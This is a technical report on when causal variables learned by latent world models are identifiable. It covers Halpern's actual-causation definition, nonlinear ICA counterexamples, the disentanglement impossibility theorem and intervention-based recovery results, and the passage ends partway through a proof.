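# Identifiability of causal variables in learned latent world models

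## World models, causal variables and actual causes

A latent world model is a neural network that compresses observations, typically camera images, into a short list of numbers called latent variables and predicts how they will change, often given an action. Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies when these variables match the causal variables behind the observations, such as the position of a cup or the force of a push. In this field, latent variables are called identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same ones, up to a stated ambiguity such as their order or units.

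Which variables a world model learns matters little for prediction alone, because a model can forecast well with variables no human would recognise. It starts to matter when someone wants to use the model to explain an outcome, and in particular to judge whether a specific action caused it. Such a judgement is about particular variables taking particular values, so two models that forecast equally well but represent the scene with different variables might support different judgements.

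### What a latent world model computes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with popularising the training of a controller inside a compressed model of its environment, and describes the core of such a model as an encoder and a predictor. The encoder e maps the observation at time t to a latent state, z_t = e(o_t). The predictor gives a distribution over the next latent state given the current one and the action, z_{t+1} ~ p(· | z_t, a_t). Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined trajectory, called a rollout, without further images.

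Some models have a third part, a decoder, which turns the latent state back into an observation. In DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, decoder networks reconstruct observations and predict rewards, while the policy learns from latent trajectories (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). Other models have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict the encoding of the next frame rather than the frame itself, and systems such as *ActField* (2026) predict many steps ahead this way without generating images.

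Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small and unusually simple JEPA, with about 15 million parameters. It learns from recorded video frames and the actions that went with them, with no rewards and no annotations. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the actual next frame. This term alone can be minimised by an encoder that maps every image to the same constant, which makes prediction perfect but useless. The second term prevents this by pushing the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. It does so by testing the states along many randomly chosen directions. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, runs many action sequences through the predictor, and searches for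 the one whose final latent state is closest to the goal's.

This procedure does not give any single coordinate of z a particular meaning. Suppose we multiply every encoding in the trained model by the same rotation matrix and adjust the predictor to match. Rotation preserves distances, so the prediction error is unchanged. An isotropic Gaussian is also unchanged by rotation, so the second term stays the same on average. The planning cost is also a distance, so the robot picks the same actions. But a coordinate that used to track a block's height may now mix that height with the gripper's position. If the network can represent both versions, the training objective does not favor either. Adding a decoder does not solve this by itself, because the decoder can be adjusted to reverse the rotation before it draws the picture.

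Latent variables are learned without names. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, make this point about Dreamer, whose learned states need not have any explicit causal or semantic interpretation. A name such as "height" comes from a researcher who inspects a coordinate afterwards.

### Causal variables and the mixing function

Most work on causality does not face this difficulty because it starts with known variables, such as a patient's dose or a country's birth rate. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) identified this assumption as the gap between causal inference and machine learning, and set out a research programme for discovering high-level causal variables from low-level data. The field has grown quickly since. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) lists ten papers from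 2021 to 2024 on just one of its tasks, separating the high-level variables from one another.

The standard formal object is the structural causal model, a set of variables each of which has an equation:

X_i := f_i(PA_i, E_i)

Here PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, and E_i stands for everything outside the model that also affects X_i. (Schölkopf and colleagues write U for these inputs, but this report uses E to keep U free for an example below.) The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program, so the right side determines the left but not the reverse. For example, air pressure determines a barometer's reading, but forcing the needle down does not change the air pressure.

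A purely statistical model lacks the direction of causation. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with storks, whose numbers are a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, observational data on the two quantities cannot distinguish these explanations, which make different predictions only when an intervention changes the stork population.

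Such a change is an intervention. A perfect intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its causes, as when someone clamps a robot's arm at a fixed angle. A soft intervention alters the equation or its unmodelled input but may leave the variable dependent on its causes, as extra friction in the joint would. Structural models also support counterfactuals about a single past case. To compute one, we keep the unmodelled inputs at the values they had in that case (the context), change one equation, and recompute everything downstream. A causal graph with probabilities attached is enough to predict the effects of interventions but not to compute these counterfactuals, and judgements about what caused what in a particular case depend on them.

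In causal representation learning, the learner observes an image X = G(S_1, …, S_n), where the S_i are the causal variables and G is an unknown non-linear function called the mixing function. The learner usually has no labels for the S_i. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds two common assumptions, that there are far fewer causal variables than pixels and that G is injective, so no two states of the world produce the same image. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate mixing with a robotic hand holding a cube. When one finger moves and the cube falls, the only causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the cube, but many pixels change. A change of lighting could alter every pixel.

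Can a learner recover the S_i from X? From passive observation alone it cannot, as Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, state at the outset, so every positive result has to add some further kind of data or assumption. What counts as success also needs care. Kori and Russo give a definition that covers most cases. Take a class of candidate world models and a data regime, meaning a specification of what the learner gets to see. The class is identifiable up to an equivalence ~ if

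P(W₁) = P(W₂) implies W₁ ~ W₂

where P(W) is the distribution of observable data that model W generates under that regime. Any two models that agree on all the data may then differ only in ways that ~ declares harmless. Demanding W₁ = W₂ outright would be too strict. Kori and Russo's example is a robot facing a red and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and the other stores it in its second, and after a consistent relabelling the two can make identical predictions and decisions.

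Two kinds of ambiguity are common. Under component-wise recovery, each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, in unknown order. This separates the true variables but leaves their identities and units undetermined. Under linear recovery, the learned variables are an invertible linear mixture of the true ones, so a single coordinate may combine several of them. The rotated latent space above is a special case of linear recovery. Both definitions assume a perfect fit to the full data distribution, so a real network trained on a finite dataset can fail to achieve either kind of recovery even where the theorem holds.

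### Actual causes

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the term "actual causality" for causation in a particular case, such as "David's smoking caused his cancer", as distinct from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The oldest test for actual causality is the but-for test, which lawyers use. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

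The but-for test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause, although almost everyone thinks it was. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption.

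Halpern's definition is a repair of the but-for test. Let X = x be a candidate cause (one variable's value or several variables' values together) and let φ be the outcome. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables and an alternative value x′ such that, if X took the value x′ while every variable in W stayed at its actual value, φ would not have happened.
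- **AC3.** X is minimal, in that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

The set W is the contingency. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every single-variable but-for cause is also an actual cause.

Halpern applies this to the bottle using five variables. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters. The equations are SH := ST, BH := 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit, and BS := 1 if either stone hits. In the actual case, ST = BT = SH = BS = 1 and BH = 0.

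| Change | Held at its actual value | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the actual case) | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row applies the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. The third row fixes this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy refrains, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's stone still hits, and the bottle still breaks when any other variable is held at its actual value. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) also checks the two throws together as one candidate cause. The pair passes AC1 and AC2 but fails AC3, because Suzy's throw is enough by itself.

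The definition holds the variables in W at their actual values because allowing any contingency can give the wrong answer. Supposing that Billy had not thrown would make the bottle's shattering depend on Suzy's throw, but supposing that Suzy had not thrown would make it depend on Billy's, wrongly counting his throw as a cause. Earlier versions of the definition allowed such suppositions and needed an extra sufficiency condition to block the bad ones. Limiting W to actual values removes the need for that condition. Halpern does not claim to have proved the resulting definition correct, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. He argues that it is simpler than its predecessors and gives reasonable answers on the standard problem cases, sometimes with help from a further account of what is normal.

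All of this depends on having SH and BH in the model. If the model has only the two throws and the bottle, with the equation "BS is 1 if either throws", Suzy and Billy play symmetrical roles. Under Halpern's definition, neither throw is then a cause on its own, only the two together. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, used the older definition, under which each throw counts as a cause in the small model, but their conclusion holds for both definitions. Once someone has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, but the choice of variables is partly subjective, so judgements of actual causation are too. They compare the modeller to a lawyer who must be able to justify a choice of variables to the other side. In a latent world model, the variables come from training, and there is no modeller to justify them.

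### The bumped table

A small example will carry the argument from here on. A vase stands on a table. A person bumps the table with strength U = 1. At the same moment a robot nearby moves its arm by a = 1, where the alternative was to keep still, a = 0. The vase falls if the bump has strength 0.8 or more, whatever the arm does. With V = 1 for "the vase falls", the structural model is

U := E_U
a := E_a
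V := 1 if U ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0

and the context is E_U = 1, E_a = 1. The vase falls.

The bump is an actual cause, because setting U to 0, or to any other value below 0.8, keeps the vase up without holding any other variable fixed. The robot's movement is not a cause. Setting a to 0 leaves U at 1, so the vase still falls. Apart from the outcome, U is the only other variable that could be held fixed, and holding it at 1 changes nothing, so AC2 fails. The bump and the movement together fail AC3, since the bump alone suffices.

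This verdict depends on two modelling choices. The first is to make the bump one of the model's own variables. In Halpern's framework, unmodelled inputs are background and can never be causes, so the bump could not be a cause of anything if it were left among them. The second is to round the bump's strength, U, which is continuous, because Halpern assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values. Rounding U to steps of 0.1 changes nothing here, but latent variables are often continuous too, so the same question arises for them.

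The verdict matters in practice if designers use it to train the robot. To discourage breakage, they could subtract a penalty c only when V = 1 and the robot's own action was an actual cause of it. Penalising every broken vase would punish the robot for accidents it had no part in and reward some odd behaviour, such as keeping people away from tables. Under the causal rule, the penalty in the bumped-table case is zero. The opposite verdict would make it c, and training would push the robot away from a harmless movement. In other cases, wrongly finding that the robot's action was not a cause would leave real damage unpenalised.

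Existing latent world models already contain something close to this idea. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, split each change in the latent state into a world effect and an action effect. The world effect is the change to expect with the same history but a null action:

Δz_world = E[z_{t+1} | history, a_t = 0] − z_t

The action effect is whatever remains. Ordinary training appears to have difficulty getting this split right. On a standard block-pushing task, LeWorldModel reached its goals 94% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added gravity that kept the block sliding regardless of the action, success dropped to 32%, and retraining with 30% of the data showing no action at all left it at 30%. An extra training objective aimed at the split raised LeWorldModel's success by 13.1 percentage points on average over three tasks of this kind. These figures measure planning, so the improvement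 is only indirect evidence that the model attributes a given outcome to the right source.

For the bumped table, the null-action comparison gives the same answer as Halpern's definition: the vase falls whether or not the robot acts, so the fall is attributed to the environment. They disagree in cases of pre-emption. If the arm had knocked the vase over an instant before the bump would have done so, the null-action comparison would still show a fallen vase and attribute no effect to the robot. The robot would be in Suzy's position, and Halpern's definition would count its movement as a cause, provided the model has one variable for whether the arm struck the vase and another for whether the bump toppled it while it was still standing. A designer who wants to hold the robot responsible in such cases needs to identify actual causes, which requires a model with the right variables.

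The robot has to learn those variables from camera frames and a log of its own commands. The coordinates of its latent vector could represent the bump and the arm separately, or they could be blends of the two that predict the next frame just as well. In terms of the true variables, the bump caused the fall and the robot did not. Is that verdict still fixed when the variables are learned?

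## What passive observation leaves undetermined

A passive learner receives only images, with no record of actions, no labels and no deliberate changes to the scene. In the simplest version, each image is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the order of the images carries no information. Researchers have proved the strongest negative results for this setting, and they hold even when the causal variables do not influence one another.

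Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers statistically independent variables from mixtures of them. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classical result for a linear mixing function G. If at most one of the variables is Gaussian, any two linear models that fit the data have the same variables up to order and scale. Camera images are not linear mixtures, and for the non-linear case *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted.

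### Independent variables from any two measurements

The core of the proof goes back to a construction that Darmois published in 1952, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) recount in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Take two observed numbers x₁ and x₂ with any joint density, and define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)
y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

y₁ is the percentile of x₁ among all scenes, and y₂ is the percentile of x₂ among scenes that share the same x₁. Percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and y₂ has this distribution at every value of x₁. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, y₁ and y₂ are independent. The original variables can also be recovered, because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂.

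The bumped table shows how wrong the result can be. Suppose that across many scenes the bump strength U and the arm movement a vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the camera yields x₁ = U + a and x₂ = U − a. In scenes where U + a is at most 1, the recipe gives

y₁ = (U + a)² / 2
y₂ = U / (U + a)

A different formula covers the larger totals. The learned variables are a measure of the total movement and the bump's share of it. They are independent, and a decoder can reproduce every image from them, but neither corresponds to the bump or the arm. If U drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while a stays at 0.2, y₁ drops from 0.32 to 0.125 and y₂ from 0.75 to 0.6. Linear ICA would have found U and a here, since uniform variables are not Gaussian. The learner can arrive at the wrong variables only because it may use non-linear functions.

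Starting from x₂ instead of x₁ gives another such pair. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we can also transform the measurements first, so almost any function of the data could pass for an independent component. Knowing the distributions of the true variables doesn't help either, because we can transform y₁ and y₂ separately to match them.

### A rotation that depends on distance

We can also start from the true variables and scramble them without changing their distribution. First convert each independent variable S_i to a standard Gaussian variable z_i by matching percentiles. This changes the units of each variable but does not mix them. For two variables, the joint density is now

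p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−r²/2), where r² = z₁² + z₂²

It depends only on r, the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, use a rotation by a fixed angle as one of their standard counterexamples. But the angle need not be fixed. Let it be any smooth function θ(r) and define

T(z) = R(θ(r)) z

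where R(θ) is the matrix that rotates the plane by θ. In polar coordinates, T sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + θ(r)). We can undo it, because r stays the same and tells us how far to turn back. It also preserves area: each thin ring turns rigidly, and neighbouring rings slide past each other without stretching. Since the density depends only on r, and T changes neither r nor area, T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. Its two coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians.

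However, the transformed coordinates no longer have their original meaning. With θ(r) = πr/2, T moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the point (2, 0) to (−2, 0). At distance 1 from the origin, the value of the first coordinate moves to the second, while at distance 2 it stays in the first with its sign reversed. No single reordering, rescaling or linear unmixing corrects this everywhere, so neither component-wise nor linear recovery holds. The rival model applies T after the original encoder and T⁻¹ before the original decoder. It then assigns each image the same probability as the original model does.

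The function θ could also be zero everywhere except on the ring between r = 1 and r = 1.5. The two models' latent variables then differ in about 28% of scenes and are identical in the rest. A researcher who checked the coordinates only on scenes outside the ring would not detect the difference.

LeWorldModel's Gaussian regulariser cannot rule out T, because T preserves the Gaussian distribution exactly. The prediction term might rule it out, because T changes the distances between successive states, but a model trained on separate images has no prediction term.

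### The 2019 theorem on disentanglement

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem under the name disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates tracks one underlying factor of variation, and many methods have tried to learn such representations from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018; published 2019) proved that no such method can succeed on arbitrary data.

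One theorem concerns a latent vector z with at least two dimensions and independent coordinates, so that p(z) = ∏ p(z_i). It states that infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while every partial derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is non-zero. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) explains that changing any one coordinate of z therefore changes every coordinate of f(z).

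A fixed rotation shows why this is true. We convert z to Gaussian variables, rotate them by 45 degrees, and convert back. Both conversions are strictly increasing in each coordinate, so each partial derivative of the combined map has the same sign as the matching entry of the rotation matrix. At 45 degrees none of these entries is zero, so no partial derivative is zero either. Nearby angles also work, which gives the infinite family.

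Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The data are equally consistent with a world whose true factors are f(z), and for that world the same representation is completely entangled. A learner that sees only images cannot distinguish the two worlds, even with unlimited data.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only independent latents, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. They do not claim that disentanglement is hopeless on real data. Real scenes have structure that the theorem ignores, and in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) they allow that training might naturally settle on z rather than f(z). Work cited by Buchholz and colleagues offers some support for this,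 showing that variational autoencoders, a common type of encoder-decoder network, tend to learn decoders in which different latents change the image in perpendicular directions, and that these networks often find meaningful factors. But this tendency does not guarantee that training will recover z, and we cannot tell from the images alone whether it did in a given case.

The field now takes the theorem as a starting point. In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) cite it alongside the 1999 result as the reason any guarantee needs further information, which they get from interventions.

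### Removing the arrows

Causal influence between the variables makes the problem worse. Let D be how far the vase slides when someone bumps the table, and suppose

U := E_U
D := U/2 + E_D
X = G(U, D)

where E_U and E_D are independent. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

X = G(E_U, E_U/2 + E_D) = G̃(E_U, E_D)

G̃ is as good a mixing function as G, because (E_U, E_D) and (U, D) determine each other. The new model has two independent latent variables and no causal structure, and it produces the same images with the same probabilities. The vase's displacement is no longer one of the model's variables. The decoder now contains the displacement's dependence on the bump, and draws the vase further along when the bump is stronger.

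The same substitution works for any structural causal model without cycles, as long as each equation is invertible in its own unmodelled input. Solving the equations in causal order gives S = F(E), so the new mixing function applies F and then G. For linear models, Hyvärinen and colleagues rewrite x = Bx + e, where B holds the strengths of the causal influences, as x = (I − B)⁻¹e, which is an ICA model. If the variables x are observed, the inputs are independent and non-Gaussian, and there are no cycles, ICA recovers (I − B)⁻¹ and with it the causal graph. But when an unknown function G hides the variables, (I − B)⁻¹ combines with G, and passive data cannot separate the two.

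Substitution can add arrows as well as remove them. Given independent latents E₁ and E₂, we can define S₁ = E₁ and S₂ = E₂ + cE₁ for any number c and let the decoder subtract the extra term. The same images are then compatible with an influence of any strength from S₁ to S₂, and swapping the roles of the two variables reverses its direction. Gresele and colleagues note that the percentile construction produces independent outputs even when the original causal variables are dependent.

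Passive data are much more informative when the causal variables are visible, but they can still leave the causal graph undetermined. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W with linear effects b and c. If the noise is Gaussian, the data fit three different graphs. Intervening on X changes W by bc per unit in one of them and has no effect on W in the other two. More data do not help, but assuming non-Gaussian noise makes the directions identifiable. When the variables are hidden and the decoder is unrestricted, this assumption no longer helps, because we can give the latents any distribution.

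Changing the arrows can also change which events count as actual causes. In the bottle example, substituting the equations for SH and BH into the bottle's equation gives the reduced model, in which Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. The decoder can still draw her stone striking first, so the images are the same and provide no evidence against the reduced model. A learner that prefers fewer latent variables would have a reason to choose it.

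### Invariance is not enough

The stability of causal mechanisms might help a learner identify causal variables. The equation that produces an outcome from its causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables, whereas a correlation may change. Researchers have used this invariance to find the real causes among observed candidates. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) asked in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* whether it also works when the causes are hidden.

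They gave the learner far more than passive data. It sees images X = g(Z) of hidden variables Z, together with an outcome Y that Z causes, across environments in which interventions set the hidden variables to arbitrary values. No intervention touches Y directly. The learner looks for a decoder g and a predictor f that minimise the error in the worst environment:

min over f and g of max over environments of E[(Y − f(g⁻¹(X)))²]

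If Z were visible and the interventions covered all its variables, the true causal mechanism would be the only solution. With Z hidden, Bing and colleagues proved that only the combined function f∘g⁻¹, from image to prediction, is unique. For any invertible function Ψ,

f∘g⁻¹ = (f∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘g⁻¹)

so the encoder can scramble the variables with Ψ and the predictor can unscramble them again. The error is the same in every environment.

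Requiring f to be linear does not force Ψ to be linear. Suppose the damage to the vase is Y = U plus noise and does not depend on the robot's arm, a. A linear predictor needs one learned variable that tracks U, but the other can be a + U, a + U³ or any other function of a and U that keeps the pair invertible. Bing and colleagues proved that some freedom of this kind remains for every non-zero linear mechanism with two or more hidden variables. The learned variable for the arm can therefore be mixed with U even though the arm has no effect on the damage, which matters in the bumped table example because the verdict there is about the arm.

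None of this is a problem for a designer who only wants to predict damage reliably. The theorem also covers only methods that use the environments through the error in predicting Y. Methods that compare the distributions of the latent variables across environments extract more information from interventions.

### What restrictions buy

All of these counterexamples rely on the freedom to choose the decoder or the latent variables. The scrambled decoder, which undoes T before drawing the image, is usually more contorted than the original. Some restrictions on how contorted the decoder can be, or on the kind of latent variable, rule out many of the rival models, but it is hard to know whether they hold for the scene in front of the camera. If a restricted model cannot fit the data, that is evidence against the restriction, but a good fit is only weak evidence for it, because the percentile construction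 gives an unrestricted model that fits just as well.

**Geometry.** Gresele and colleagues proposed that the causal variables should affect the observations in perpendicular directions. Their motivating example is voices at a party, where nobody has coordinated the positions of the people speaking with one another or with the microphones. Buchholz and colleagues proved that such functions are identifiable in a weaker, local sense, but left the full question open. They also proved that conformal functions, which preserve all angles locally, are identifiable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale if the variables are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and their densities meet mild conditions. Volume-preserving functions are not identifiable, even locally. The distance-dependent rotation preserves area but shears the plane as the rings slide past each other, so requiring the function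 to preserve volume does not exclude this rotation, but requiring it to be conformal does.

Checking the perpendicularity assumption directly would require changing each true variable slightly and comparing the effects on the image, which is possible only if the variables are already known. The assumption also looks doubtful in some ordinary scenes. If the robot's arm casts a shadow on the vase, moving either the arm or the vase changes some of the same pixels, and the two changes need not be perpendicular.

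**Mixtures and piecewise-affine decoders.** Kivva and colleagues (2022) studied latents that follow a mixture of Gaussians and a mixing function that is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of flat pieces. Networks with the common ReLU activation compute functions of this type. If the mixing function is also continuous and injective, a short argument shows why this combination helps. Suppose two such models fit the data perfectly, and let h map the latents of one to those of the other.

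1. Since both decoders are piecewise affine, so is h. On one piece it has the form h(z) = Az + b.
2. On that piece, the second model's latent density must equal the first model's density after the same affine transformation. Densities of Gaussian mixtures are so smooth that if two of them agree on any small region, they agree everywhere. The two latent distributions are therefore affine copies of each other.
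3. On a neighbouring piece h must match Az + b along the shared boundary and produce the same overall distribution. It can do so only by continuing unchanged or by reflecting across the boundary. A reflection would fold the space and send two latent states to the same place, so h continues unchanged.

This recovers the variables up to a linear map and a shift, which rules out the distance-dependent rotation but still allows a coordinate to combine the bump with the arm. Separating them requires further assumptions about the mixture because a single isotropic Gaussian, for example, looks the same after any rotation.

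The result also requires the model to fit the data distribution exactly. Piecewise-affine functions with enough pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including the decoder of a scrambled model. A large ReLU network could therefore match the data distribution arbitrarily closely with latents that are far from a linear mixture of the true ones. We also can't tell from a finite dataset whether the world is exactly piecewise affine or only very nearly so.

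**Discrete latents.** *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for passive data. Its latent variables are binary, with an extension to several ordered levels, and a causal graph connects them. A second, sparse graph specifies which latents directly affect each observed variable. Given the latents, the observed variables are independent and follow distributions of a known type. Under further conditions, which the paper describes as mild, it claims that the data determine the latent distribution, both graphs and the link between latents and observations, up to a relabelling of the latents. The claim excludes a measure-zero set of parameter values, which values drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never hit.

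Discreteness rules out continuous rotations, since two binary variables have only four joint states. The states can still be permuted. For example, we could replace z₂ with a variable that is 1 when z₁ and z₂ differ. But a measurement that used to depend on z₂ alone would then depend on both z₁ and the new variable, and the sparse graph limits how many such dependencies the model may have.

The procedure that Zhang, Wang and Gu prove consistent recovers only the causal graph's Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. If two binary latents are connected, passive data cannot determine the direction of the edge between them unless we also restrict the mechanisms. We can write any joint distribution of the two as p(z₁)p(z₂ | z₁) or as p(z₂)p(z₁ | z₂), and the observations are the same either way. If the latents were "hard bump" and "vase falls",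 the model could find both without determining which one caused the other.

Some of these assumptions are testable. The strength of a bump is continuous, and if two observed variables both increase with it, they will usually remain correlated even among scenes with the same value of a binary "hard bump" variable. That correlation would violate the independence assumption and be detectable in a large enough dataset. Discrete variables are a more natural fit for educational testing, one of the applications Zhang, Wang and Gu report, because a pupil's mastery of a skill is plausibly close to yes or no. For a robot watching a table, someone would have to argue on grounds other than the data that the relevant variables take only a few distinct values.

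## What interventions on latent variables determine

A scrambled model can fit passive data because it has to match only one distribution. Suppose we instead have several datasets, called environments. They share the same camera and causal mechanisms, except that in each one an intervention has changed the mechanism of one variable. Any alternative model must now reproduce every dataset with a single decoder and represent each difference between datasets as a change to one of its own mechanisms.

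A perfect intervention in these theorems makes a variable independent of its causes. The variable's new value may be constant or vary at random from image to image. Some papers call perfect interventions "hard."

### Restoring an arrow

The vase's displacement D depends on the bump U through D := U/2 + E_D. From passive data, we could not rule out a rival model whose latent variables are U and L = D − U/2. These two variables are independent, and the rival model's decoder computes the displacement from them.

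Suppose we add a dataset in which people bump the table harder. This changes the distribution of U but not that of L, so we can also describe the change as an intervention on the rival model's first variable. The rival model therefore fits both datasets perfectly, and intervening on the cause does not rule it out.

We can add a dataset in which someone picks up the vase before each image and puts it down at a random place, regardless of the bump. D no longer depends on U, but L is still D − U/2, so L and U are now correlated. In the rival model, L and U were independent before the intervention. A perfect intervention on either variable can only remove its dependence on its causes, so it cannot make the two correlated, and the rival model does not fit the new data.

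Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied linear latent models with linear mixing functions. They proved that one dataset without interventions, plus one perfect intervention on each of the d latent variables, determines the causal graph, the target of each intervention, and the variables themselves up to order and scale. In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary. Their counterexample for d = 2 is a pair of models, one with an arrow between the latent variables and one without, whose observed covariances match both before and after an intervention that cuts the variance of the cause to a quarter. If the variables were observed directly, the worst case would require only d − 1 interventions.

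The result concerns the worst choice of intervention targets, and a better choice can determine more. With two latent variables, intervening only on the effect determines the direction of the arrow between them. Preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that this intervention still leaves the arrow's strength and the mixing function undetermined.

### Reading the variables off the covariances

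The proof uses nothing beyond covariances, and we can follow it for the bump and the vase. Suppose the camera yields x₁ = U + D and x₂ = U − D. Each noise term is then a weighted sum of the measurements:

E_U = ½x₁ + ½x₂
E_D = D − U/2 = ¼x₁ − ¾x₂

Let both noise terms have variance 1, and write the weights as vectors, v_U = (½, ½) and v_D = (¼, −¾). The inverse of the covariance matrix of x is a sum with one term per latent variable:

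Θ₀ = v_U v_Uᵀ + v_D v_Dᵀ

An intervention changes only its target's term, so everything else cancels when we subtract Θ₀ from the matrix for the new dataset.

1. Harder or more variable bumps change the variance of U, which rescales v_U without turning it. The difference is a multiple of v_U v_Uᵀ, which has rank 1. Its direction gives x₁ + x₂, the formula for U up to scale.
2. Placing the vase at random replaces v_D with a multiple of (½, −½), because D no longer involves U. The old and new vectors point in different directions, so the difference has rank 2. A rank of 2 tells us that the target has a cause.
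3. The term for U is the same in the placed-vase dataset as in the ordinary one. We can find its size, since only one multiple of v_U v_Uᵀ leaves a matrix of rank 1 when we subtract it from Θ₀. Subtracting that same term from the placed-vase matrix leaves the new term for D, whose direction gives x₁ − x₂, the formula for D.

With more variables, the procedure repeats. It first identifies variables without causes, then those whose causes it has already found. In simulations with five latent variables and ten measurements, Squires and colleagues found that the errors shrank as the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000.

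### Unrestricted mixing functions

Buchholz and others concurrently extended the linear result to the general mixing functions that images require, but only for latent variables that follow a linear Gaussian model. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows causal mechanisms of any form and only requires the mixing function to be smooth and invertible.

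At best, a learner can recover the true variables up to their order and a separate invertible function of each, together with the causal graph, relabelled to match. Solutions that differ only in these ways form an equivalence class. Interventions cannot narrow this class further, because any intervention on the true variables corresponds to an intervention on the same number of transformed variables that produces the same images. For example, if a model stores U³ in place of U, an intervention that doubles U multiplies the stored variable by eight, and the images are the same.

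This leaves the units arbitrary, so a learner can't predict the outcome of an intervention in physical units such as newtons. Some causal quantities do not depend on units. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues measure the strength of a causal arrow by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow and give the effect an independent copy of its cause as input, and every model in the equivalence class gives the same value for this measure.

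Their main theorem concerns two variables, V₁ and V₂, where V₁ causes V₂. Dataset 0 is collected without intervention, dataset 1 under a perfect intervention on V₁, and dataset 2 under a perfect intervention on V₂. The learner knows which dataset has no intervention, but not which variable was intervened on in each of the other two. Suppose a rival model with variables z₁ and z₂ also fits all three datasets, and let ψ map z to V. In every dataset, the density of z equals the density of V at ψ(z) times the volume factor |det J_ψ(z)|, which does not depend on the dataset. Let p denote the true densities and q the rival model's, with a tilde marking densities after an intervention.

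1. Divide the density in dataset 1 by the density in dataset 0. The volume factor and the mechanism of V₂ cancel, which leaves q̃₁(z₁)/q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(V₁)/p₁(V₁).
2. The left side depends only on z₁. If the ratio on the right is always rising or always falling in V₁, then V₁ can depend only on z₁.
3. In dataset 2, V₂ is independent of V₁, and z₂ is independent of z₁. For each fixed z₁, the map from z₂ to V₂ has to carry the same distribution onto the same distribution. A smooth invertible map on a line can do that only by matching percentiles, in the same or the reverse order, so it must be the same map for every z₁. Therefore V₂ depends only on z₂.

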